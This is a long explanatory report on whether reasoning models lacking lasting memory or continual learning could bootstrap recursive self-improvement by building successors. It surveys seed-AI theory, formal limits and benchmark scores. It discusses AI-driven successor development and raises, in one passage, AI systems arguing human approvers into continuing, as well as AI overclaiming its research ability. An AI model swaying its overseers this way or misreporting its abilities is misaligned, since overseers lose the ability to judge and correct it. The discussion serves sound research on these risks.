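# Can a reasoning model that lacks some abilities start recursive self-improvement by building successors that have them?

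## Seed AI and the question it poses for reasoning models

A seed AI is an AI system that can start and sustain a chain of improvements to itself or its successors, even if its own abilities are limited at the start. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system or its successor better at producing further improvements. For half a century, this was speculation. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that by 2026 start-ups were pursuing it as a business, and Anthropic had warned in *When AI builds itself* that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

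The systems behind this change are reasoning models, language models that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their abilities are very uneven. A reasoning model can solve mathematical and programming problems that most specialists cannot, and Conitzer, a game theorist and AI researcher, finds that his colleagues can now hardly name a concrete task that they are confident AI won't be able to do soon. Yet on its own, the model remembers nothing from one session to the next. Someone who spends an afternoon explaining the quirks of a laboratory's equipment to it has to explain them again the next morning, unless other software has saved notes.

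Could such a model build a successor that does remember? A successor here is any later system that an AI system has wholly or partly designed, trained or assembled. If the model could build one that remembers, its forgetfulness would matter less than it seems to, because only one step in the chain would depend on a model that forgets.

### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's seed

The argument for a chain of machines building machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also forecast that somebody would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth,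 *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Good's argument starts from a machine that beats people at everything, and so also at designing machines. It doesn't cover a machine that beats people at half of these tasks and fails at the rest. But Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, came close to present practice on one point, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

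Eliezer Yudkowsky described a less demanding starting point for recursive self-improvement. In *Re: AI*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to develop nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated a single self-improving seed as the default scenario for which designers should prepare.

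*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest account of what a seed AI needs. Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement works only once a system has some general intelligence to apply to itself, so it cannot produce intelligence from an unintelligent core. The system therefore needs a full set of cognitive parts from the start (senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation). Each part may be crude, but together they must work as what he calls a "complete but imbecilic mind".

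Such a mind would at first contribute little to its own construction. It could understand only small pieces of itself, and it would improve them against clear measures that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky sorts the later course of development into epochs by who does the work:

- In the earliest, the AI does no more than an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes a program run faster without changing its design.
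- Next it improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project.
- Then it takes over a significant portion of the work, while nearly all the creativity still comes from the programmers.
- In the last epoch on his list, AI and programmers make the same kinds of improvement and the programmers are simply better at it.

He stops there on purpose, saying that parity and then AI-led development are the obvious next steps. He also says an AI can outdo humans at part of this work without matching them in every ability. Compilers already do, because they are fast and don't get bored.

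On this account, a seed differs from a very good research tool because its gains feed back into its own intelligence. Yudkowsky divides any improving process into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, which receives them. His example of weak self-improvement is human culture, in which knowledge accumulates and makes more knowledge easier to get, but human brains stay the same. In strong self-improvement, the changes improve the improver's own intelligence. His "ladder question" is whether this feedback continues, with each gain in intelligence revealing enough new improvements to reach the next. He admitted that nobody knew where open-ended improvement would begin, and theorists have since argued over whether there is a threshold.

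Yudkowsky's seed has every part in a poor form, whereas a reasoning model has some superb parts and others that are weak or absent. His paper gives hints in both directions about what that difference implies. He compares intelligence to a body whose organs depend on one another, so that removing the heart stops the whole system instead of making it less efficient. Elsewhere he grants that a mind may have an "ability surface" with hills and spikes, and holds that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to lift the rest. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models is over which comparison fits. If lasting memory is like a heart, a model without it is not a seed, but if it is only a low spot on the surface, a tall enough spike in AI research might raise it.

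Yudkowsky was also not entirely sure that general intelligence was necessary. In 2001 he advised designers to assume, for safety's sake, that self-modifying systems without it could start an open-ended build-up. In 2002 he conceded that in theory the process might not need general intelligence, since evolution didn't.

### What a reasoning model consists of

Yudkowsky had in mind a program that reads and rewrites its own code. Studying a language model's code would reveal little about what the model can do, because the code only specifies what arithmetic to perform. The model's abilities are in its weights, many billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that only training can set to useful values.

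Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed an enormous body of text through the network in small pieces. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After trillions of pieces, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, which requires much knowledge of the world, but it has no strong tendency to reason carefully.

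Reinforcement learning produces that tendency. The model attempts many problems, and a program can check the answers to many of them, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests. Each attempt includes long intermediate reasoning. Training then adjusts the weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to success more likely.

After that, the developers normally don't change the weights. Every user gets the same ones, and conversations don't alter them. Any information the model uses beyond what it learned in training must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. That text includes the instructions, the conversation, any documents and the model's own reasoning.

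The model runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, executes its commands, stores its notes and selects the text it receives at each step. The model's external memory consists of the notes, files and databases that it writes and later reads back.

The discussion below concerns three capabilities that this design leaves missing or weak. Lasting memory is the ability to retain what happened in earlier sessions and use it when it becomes relevant. Continual learning is lasting improvement from new experience after training, without losing earlier abilities. Open-world tool use means using software, services and people to reach a goal when nobody has fixed the rules, feedback and obstacles in advance. The first two are easy to confuse, but a carpenter who keeps a good diary has a lasting memory of her jobs and still becomes a better carpenter only through practice.

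The split between weights and harness also changes what "rewriting itself" can mean. A model can edit its harness in minutes, like any other program. Somebody has to pay for computation to change its weights, and for a full training run to replace them altogether. Even GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by present standards, took 168 hours to train on 32 of the best chips of the day, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*.

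Realistically, then, one model would prepare and supervise the manufacture of another. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) had already argued that if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it becomes unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He found it simpler to think of a system trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. He considered the fundamental open problem of the field to be whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

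### The work of building a successor

Anthropic divides the making of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training; researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In more detail, the stages are these:

- **Data.** Teams find, buy, clean and increasingly generate the material for training.
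- **Architecture.** Researchers choose the structure of the network, usually after many trials on small versions.
- **Training code.** Programmers turn the design into software that runs efficiently across thousands of chips.
- **Infrastructure.** Systems engineers keep the chips, storage and networks working together.
- **Training runs.** Staff pick the starting settings, watch the run for signs of trouble and intervene when it goes wrong.
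- **Practice environments.** Developers build the problems, simulated workplaces and automatic graders on which reinforcement learning depends.
- **Evaluation.** Testers measure whether the new model is in fact better, and at what.
- **Safety checks.** Specialists look for harmful behaviour, intended or otherwise, before release.

These stages are being automated at different rates, partly because of the missing capabilities. According to the Hindustan Times article, human coders will stop writing code themselves before long, but it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. That negotiation is a small example of open-world tool use within the data stage. Similarly, a long training run goes better if whoever monitors it in the fourth week remembers what went wrong in the first. A missing capability can therefore matter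 in two ways, because the successor should have it and the builder may need it to build the successor.

A trial by Conitzer is good evidence that a current AI system can carry out many of the steps on the list unaided, at small scale. As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial system to train from scratch the largest language model it could in the environment it had. From that single prompt, the system produced a working small model. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, which he attributes partly to the modest computing power an ordinary user gets. The trial is not evidence that the system could design something better than itself, and he does not claim that it is.

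### Three ways to fill a gap

How hard it is to add a missing capability depends on what has to change. For the forgetful model, the easiest remedy is to change the harness by adding a place to write notes and a routine that puts the relevant ones back into the context window. The weights don't change, and in each session the model reads about its past much as a new employee reads a predecessor's files.

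A builder could also retrain the weights by established methods. It would turn records of earlier sessions into training examples and train the model on them, so that the successor can apply the lessons without looking them up. This takes computing power and can damage the model's existing abilities.

The remaining route is to invent a new architecture or training method, such as a network with a component that stores experience as it operates, or a procedure that lets the weights keep changing in use without the damage. The builder has no existing method to follow here. Anthropic concedes that some abilities may require this kind of invention. Its example is the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, which might not come from more computing power and data, and might require replacing the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use.

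How easily a model can add a missing capability depends on what the capability requires. If a better harness is enough, a model that writes excellent software has most of what it needs to build one, and can use it the same day. If the capability needs a new training method, the model must do original research, where it is often unclear for months whether an idea is working.

### Strict and partial seeds

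People who discuss seed AI often disagree about how much human help it may have. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement only for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Both definitions describe a strict seed, in which no human supplies a needed step. A partial seed does much of the work while humans choose the goals, judge the results or provide resources such as chips and electricity. Every epoch on Yudkowsky's list involves a partial seed, so the wiki's definition is stricter than the paper from which much of the idea derives.

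Nobody has demonstrated a seed AI in the strict sense. The Hindustan Times article, from mid-2026, says that no AI model can build its own successor and that full self-improvement requires automating every task in the chain. The partial case, where AI automates only some of those tasks, is harder to judge because it is difficult to distinguish from ordinary research with good tools. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement indirect when humans and AI do the work together, and direct when the system makes all the modifications. In 2015 he did not count computer scientists using better software to develop better AI as self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stayed the same.

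He also distinguishes between being given more resources and inventing better ones. A system that receives more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself. For that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. By that test, if people only deliver chips, the machine is still doing the inventive work, though people can stop the process by ending deliveries.

A partial seed may be enough to matter in practice. In one future that Anthropic sketches, AI development is substantially automated, but humans still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic expects efficiency gains to compound even in that case.

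The boundary is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, whose members had to settle what they meant before they could agree on anything else. Does it count if humans still perform some steps but the whole process runs much faster? He thinks that already seems true today. What if the AI does everything except approve its own proposals? Conitzer worries that the people approving them would gradually lose track of what was going on and let the process continue because the AI argued that it was safe. He compares them to a judge at a bail hearing who will seldom rule against an opaque program that has labelled the defendant high-risk. Such a project would still formally be a partial seed, because humans would approve every step.

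## Whether a builder can supply an ability it lacks

Engineers routinely build machines that do things the engineers can't. A crane designer can't lift ten tonnes, and the people who write the best chess programs would lose to them every time. The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites a finding by the researcher Katja Grace that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Progress was slow, but the programmers' weakness at chess did not prevent it.

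The case for an incomplete seed AI generalises from examples like this. To give a successor an ability, a builder needs skill at making systems that have it, which is different from having the ability itself. A model that is good enough at AI research could then give its successors whatever other abilities it lacks. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave an early version of this argument, which *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes. They said the feedback loop may begin once people build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design", and they required no other superhuman ability.

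The programmers in the chess example lacked only skill at chess, which programming hardly requires. They needed a method for searching through moves, fast computers, and rules that settle who has won. They also needed to remember which of last year's ideas had failed, and to get better at programming over the decades. A reasoning model without lasting memory lacks something they used every day. So the example is good evidence about abilities that aren't used in the building work, but little evidence about those that are.

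### Whether AI research is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". He argues that AI research requires neither robotics nor laboratory biology, which doubters expect to remain hard for AI for a long time. AI research happens on computers, and he describes it as a short cycle of reading the literature, thinking of a question, writing an experiment and interpreting the result. Some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were also very simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output.

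By simple extrapolation, he expected AI systems to match or exceed the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Millions of copies would then build far more capable systems, which would solve robotics. This is the builder argument on a large scale, in which only the later systems gain the missing ability.

However, Aschenbrenner describes automated researchers that already have much of what a reasoning model lacks. They learn from each of their copies and build up "the equivalent of millennia of experience". A laboratory has to train only one of them in its ways of working and can then replicate it, which helps only if that researcher retains what it learned. He also tells of an intern at a leading laboratory who kept suggesting experiments, which a senior researcher kept saying were unnecessary because the result was predictable. Years of experiments had given the senior researcher that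 intuition. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems could acquire a better one, for instance if developers train them to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. That may be so, but this would add continual learning from outside, and somebody would have to carry it out.

He concedes part of this. If AI automates 70 per cent of a job, the remaining 30 per cent soon limits the speed of the whole job, and the last tenth of an AI researcher's work might be especially hard to automate. He guessed that this would cause a delay of a couple of years. He considers the supply of computing power for experiments a more serious bottleneck. He also repeats a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury, which he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Bradbury argues that if extra research effort sped up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning would contribute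 more to the leading laboratories than the little they do now.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, dispute that research is such a narrow job. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they took the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only 6 need abstract reasoning alone, which they take to include writing and coding. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those 6. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found a great deal of physical work and complicated computer use. An AI that could fully automate research would have to operate software on its own, coordinate with human teams, keep very complex projects on course for a long time and handle equipment. They argue that an AI able to do all this could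 also do most other jobs.

Medical science is a poor test of Aschenbrenner's claim because he chose AI research for its lack of lab work. The labels are also guesses by two authors and a language model. But AI research differs only in not needing the lab equipment. It still involves keeping a long project on course, which is close to lasting memory, and working through unfamiliar software and other people, which is open-world tool use. If these are part of the job, a system that can do the whole job already has them, and "just AI research" covers more abilities than the phrase suggests.

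Erdil and Barnett add that research needs data from experiments as well as good ideas, so a builder that is short of chips can't fully make up for the shortage by thinking harder. AI can't yet automate AI research, according to an October 2026 Epoch AI post by David Owen and Lynette Bye, which is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### Von Neumann's constructor and its blueprint

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered a version of this problem when he asked how a machine could make something as complicated as itself. The machines he knew made only simpler things, whereas animals reproduce and, over many generations, evolve into more complex forms. He concluded that there must be a critical level of "complication", by which he meant roughly the difficulty of what a machine can do. A machine below that level builds only simpler machines, so complexity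 falls with each generation, but a machine above it can build others at least as complex as itself, and complexity can then grow explosively.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe his design in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The machine floats in a container with an almost unlimited supply of elementary parts. It consists of a constructor A, which can build any machine from a blueprint; a copier B, which duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it; and a controller C. It also carries a blueprint of itself, written φ(A+B+C). Reproduction takes three steps:

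1. C has B copy the blueprint.
2. C has A follow one copy and assemble a new A+B+C from loose parts.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses the blueprint both as instructions and as a thing to copy, so the blueprint doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, which would contain another picture, and so on forever. Von Neumann could also attach an extra device D, which the offspring inherit as long as the blueprint describes it. A random change to the part of the blueprint that covers A, B or C can leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to D may give them a new ability, which they pass on.

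The constructor is the part of von Neumann's design that matters most for a builder that lacks an ability. If something supplies the blueprint, it can assemble a machine that does things no constructor can do. The design proves that a machine can reproduce without loss, assuming that parts are plentiful and the constructor is universal, but its only sources of a better blueprint are accident and selection. Von Neumann also never defined complication exactly, so nobody can calculate the critical size for a language model.

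A laboratory already has a blueprint for its current model in the training code and the file of weights, which any computer can copy. But a model that only copies them will produce another forgetful model. To produce one that remembers, it would need to do research to create a new blueprint.

### Hall on universality and the bootstrap fallacy

If people build an AI that matches human intelligence, that AI could presumably build another at the same level. But as Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI*, it doesn't follow that either the people or the AI could go on to build ever better minds. Hall calls the level at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", by analogy with the universality of computers, and asks whether this level exists and whether humans have reached it.

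Many AI researchers thought that a machine could not improve itself without bound, and they called the idea that it could the bootstrap fallacy. They had half a century of evidence. Programs that learned from experience did so only within a predefined area, and they eventually stopped improving. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to unbounded self-improvement. They seemed to work well at first but then, in Hall's words, "ran out of steam". Hall grants that the criticism is true of many particular programs, but a record of failures can't establish that it is true of all possible programs.

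He takes two further arguments against universality seriously. The first is that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it, and humans may have a similar limit at a higher level. The second is that any learner needs built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find. Stronger assumptions speed up learning but narrow what the learner can ever discover.

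Hall's most persuasive counterexample is the scientific community. Individual scientists get information into long-term memory at a "dismally low" rate, get stuck in their assumptions, grow old and die. But science keeps going because others can try different assumptions until some of them fit, and Hall sees no upper bound on what the community can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which would be universal even if no member were.

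This is encouraging for a forgetful model, because it shows a group overcoming the memory limits of its members. But those members were much less limited than a reasoning model. No scientific community has ever consisted of people who forget each day's work overnight and know it only from their notes. Hall's claim that science has no ceiling is also an extrapolation from its history so far, not a proof.

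Hall thought that the average person might fall just short of universality, so that unlimited improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected a slow start partly for this reason, and partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Reasoning models developed in a different order, and programming is among their strongest skills.

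### Chalmers's extendible method

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument precise enough for opponents to see which premise they had to deny. He begins with the idea of an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in ever finer detail is not extendible either, because a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. He thinks machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, more intelligent AI should follow soon after, unless human intelligence is at or near a limit.

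Machine learning produced today's reasoning models, so the method is extendible in Chalmers's sense. But extending a method may strengthen the abilities it already produces without adding one it leaves out. For example, if developers train a model in the usual way and then freeze its weights, improving the training gives a better model, but its weights are still frozen.

Chalmers's argument that the chain continues beyond the first step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption and describes three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Or greater intelligence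 might not make a system better at designing other systems.

Chalmers then restates the argument without the notion of intelligence, and this version fits reasoning models better. Let G be a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming ability is one of his candidates. Let H be some other capacity that people care about. H will increase with G if the two are correlated. Chalmers notes that it is even enough for G to be correlated with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. In his example, skill at design is unlikely to make the designer happy, but it might help the designer create happy systems.

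This argument becomes the clearest form of the builder argument if lasting memory replaces happiness. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premise that skill at AI research brings the ability to create systems that remember is in doubt. Whether it does is an empirical question about AI research. Chalmers also allows that the process could in principle start from a system far below human level, although it wasn't obvious to him that any such system could start it.

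### The Gödel machine

One theoretical design for a self-improving system comes with a guarantee that every change is for the better. This is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It runs two programs side by side. One deals with whatever problems the machine faces. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the machine's own initial software. It is looking for a proof of one kind of statement:

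u(rewrite now) > u(don't rewrite now)

Here u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it kept searching, including finding a better rewrite later. A proof therefore establishes that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for any alternative, and Schmidhuber's theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense. He assumes consistent axioms and a goal that can be stated formally. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof, so an optimal Gödel machine might never rewrite itself.

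Chalmers observed in 2010 that nobody had implemented Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and that the practical obstacles were large. For a reasoning model they look prohibitive. Nobody knows how to prove from axioms that a change to billions of weights will let a model remember earlier conversations with a user. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and tests. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system named after Schmidhuber's design, relies on benchmarks.

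### A requirement of self-knowledge

Zhang and colleagues themselves ask what a system must contain if it is to rewrite itself with no outside help. Their starting point is Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computer programs. Take any procedure f that turns every program into some program and always finishes. Then there is at least one program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

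φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

where φ_e stands for what program e computes. In practice this means that a program can work with its own source code without anyone handing it a copy. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own text.

In this construction, f has three stages. It simulates a program for at most T steps, scores the result with an evaluator V, and uses a modifier M to write a revised program. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that some program ω runs these three stages on itself. The limit T ensures that the procedure always finishes, as the theorem requires. The output is a new program that can repeat the process. If V and M are good, each version should improve on the last.

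They prove three main results about programs of this kind:

- **Reach.** Such a program can turn into any other program through a chain of rewrites. This is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that runs through all possible texts in order, so it establishes that good successors are reachable and gives no way of picking them out.
- **Self-description.** Suppose that a finite system can make any specified change to any part of itself, and that nobody supplies its code. It must then be able to write out its whole source, because "change nothing" is one of the changes it can make. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store a compact description and have some component that expands it. This is von Neumann's blueprint and constructor again.
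- **Foresight.** No procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement.

The paper's larger claim, that a system needs this kind of self-knowledge to sustain recursive self-improvement, is explicitly a conjecture. The paper calls the required capacity introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operations, not conscious experience.

A review of other researchers' experiments concludes that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models have some knowledge of what they can and can't do, but they predict their own behaviour weakly and detect their own errors unreliably. Their attempts at self-modification stop yielding gains after a few rounds. Some of the evidence conflicts. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained for the task, whereas a study of 21 models found no sign of such an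 advantage. The review also points out that a model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window, so it can't read them all at once.

The self-description result is a smaller obstacle for a model that builds a successor than it seems, because it covers systems that receive no outside copy of their code and can make every possible change. In a laboratory, the weights are files on a disk, and a training program can alter them without the model reading them. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system doesn't need an internal description if an operator gives it its own code, although they would then say that the improvement isn't autonomous. A builder also doesn't have to be capable of every change to make a useful one. But a builder that can't predict how its successor will behave has to find out by testing, and its progress then depends on how good the tests are.

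### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy collected the objections to recursive self-improvement in 2015. One of them, if it were sound, would show that a model cannot build a successor with abilities the model lacks. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X, but rewrites itself and then can. The rewriting was then part of solving X, so the program could solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy's informal summary is that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the one it produces.

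The proof that a builder can't supply an ability it lacks works only if "can solve" includes "can build something that solves". By that definition, programmers who wrote world-class chess programs were world-class players, even if they played poorly themselves. A forgetful model may already have a memory in this sense, but the proof doesn't show that it couldn't build a successor that has one in the ordinary sense.

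Another objection is that a program can't output another of greater algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that in a series of self-improving programs, the complexity of the nth is at most on the order of log n, which would mean that knowledge grows very slowly. These results apply to programs that get no new information from outside, but a builder can train its successor on text, measurements and experimental results. Complexity also differs from ability. The rules of Go and a learning algorithm take up little space, but AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by playing against itself after first learning from human games.

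Some of his other limits apply mainly to machines that require proof. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving its own soundness. Both are obstacles for a Gödel machine that requires certainty about its successors. An engineer who runs a new model for a week and examines the results can do without certainty, but will sometimes be wrong.

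Two of Yampolskiy's obstacles are harder to dismiss. The first is that small errors that do no visible harm can pass from one generation to the next and accumulate, until the system misjudges its own successors or breaks down. The second is that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Growing more intelligent might make this worse if complexity grows faster than intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, but almost all the variations along the way failed, and a laboratory with one training cluster cannot run that many failed experiments.

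Yampolskiy accepts that physics limits any computer. He thinks present systems are probably so far below those limits that even a bounded process would appear to people to produce superintelligence.

### A dependency test

None of these results shows whether a given gap will stop a given builder. The "dependency test" described here is more useful for that. Both the test and its name were invented for this report. The test starts with a missing ability M and one specific way of building it.

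1. List everything the work requires, including knowledge, skills, data, equipment, feedback, permission and time.
2. Beside each item, write down who or what can supply it: the builder, its tools or other people.
3. If every item has a supplier, the step succeeds. If M itself is on the list and nothing can stand in for it, the step stalls.

A step can also fail for want of something else, such as chips, but then the missing ability is not to blame.

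The same model can pass on one task and get into difficulty on another. Here M is lasting memory.

| What the work requires | Writing a note-keeping program in one session | Running a year of experiments on a new training method |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | The model's weights | The weights at first, then increasingly the results of its own experiments |
| Means of carrying out the work | The harness | The harness and a large supply of chips |
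| Feedback | A short automatic test | Comparisons between trained models, often after days or weeks |
| Permission | Someone who lets the program into the harness | Someone who pays for the chips all year |
| Recall of earlier work | The context window | Lasting memory, or a substitute for it |

In the first case, a developer asks a model without lasting memory to write a program that saves notes and retrieves them later. The request, the code and the error messages all fit in the context window, and the model finishes in an afternoon. It doesn't need lasting memory to check the result either, because a short script can save a fact, open a new session, ask for the fact and compare the answer. M is not on the list, so the step succeeds, and the next session starts with notes that earlier sessions did not have.

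In the second case, the same model tries to develop a training method that lets a model keep learning in its weights after release, and it runs several hundred experiments over the year. In October it has an idea similar to one that failed in February, but the earlier idea failed only because of a faulty data file. The model needs both facts to decide whether to try again. M is therefore now on the list, and the model's success depends on what substitutes for M. The substitute could be the note-keeping program from the first case, human colleagues who brief the model each morning, or regular retraining on the records of past experiments.

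These substitutes will probably work better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A table of scores is easy to store and search. The reason for February's failure is harder to store and find, because nobody may have realised in February that it was worth writing down, and in October the model has to think to look for it. The kind of intuition that Aschenbrenner's senior researcher had about which experiments were not worth running is harder still, because experts often can't put such knowledge into words. The list itself is also uncertain here, because nobody knows exactly what it takes to invent a new method.

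If human colleagues remember what the model's notes leave out, the project may get through the year, but the model is then a partial seed. A strict seed would have to rely on its own notes and any retraining it can run itself.

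## What test scores say about the ability to do AI research

A seed AI may lack other abilities, but it has to be good at AI research. Reasoning models score very high on tests of mathematics and programming. AI researchers use both every day, but these skills are only part of the job, so the scores are only partial evidence that the models can do AI research.

Suppose a team suspects that a model learns faster if its training begins with easy material. The team first has to choose this question over many others that could use the same chips. It then has to design the experiment, deciding how large the models should be, how often to repeat each run and which result would count against the idea. Finally, it has to carry out the experiment, which means writing the code, training the models and fixing whatever breaks.

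Anthropic describes the careers of its staff in similar terms. New employees fix a button that doesn't work, more experienced ones find out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its Claude models can already match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, and can find their own method for solving a vague problem. Large gaps remain when the models have to choose the goal.

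### Scores in mathematics and coding

According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released in September 2026 scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4. The tier is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of a slightly different set. Newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, have almost no room to improve on this test.

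Coding tests leave more room, as some of the scores that OpenAI published with Astra show:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
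| FrontierCode 1.1, main set (coding) | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and for each one it used the best result at any effort setting. Even so, Astra scored lower than Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, with 57.2 per cent against 65.0.

The low scores may soon rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best models now take only months to score close to 100 per cent on tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

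### What a test fixes in advance

Before a model sees a FrontierMath problem, someone has decided that the question is worth asking and worked out the answer, so that a program can compare it with the model's. The model can work on the problem in a single session. Coding tests are similar, except that automatic checks on the finished program replace the known answer.

Researchers start without knowing whether their question has a useful answer. The evidence may take weeks to arrive, and no program can check whether they have understood it correctly.

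Astra has gone beyond problems with known answers. For more than ten years, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. However, mathematicians had chosen this question long before, and a reader can check a proof step by step without running anything. An AI researcher has to show by experiment that a new training method works, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

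Most tests of AI research have the same limits as the coding tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that these tests give an agent (a model that works through a harness with tools) a number to improve and a program that measures it. In PostTrainBench, for example, the agent trains small language models to answer questions better. The agent can keep trying changes until the number rises, but it can't learn this way which hypotheses are worth testing or when to abandon an approach and start over.

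The automatic checker can also be wrong. SWE-bench, a standard coding test, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that human programmers had screened. The auditors examined the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

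Because of these two flaws, a model can fail despite writing a sound fix, or pass by remembering the published one. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the training data more than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Mathematics tests can contain errors too. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

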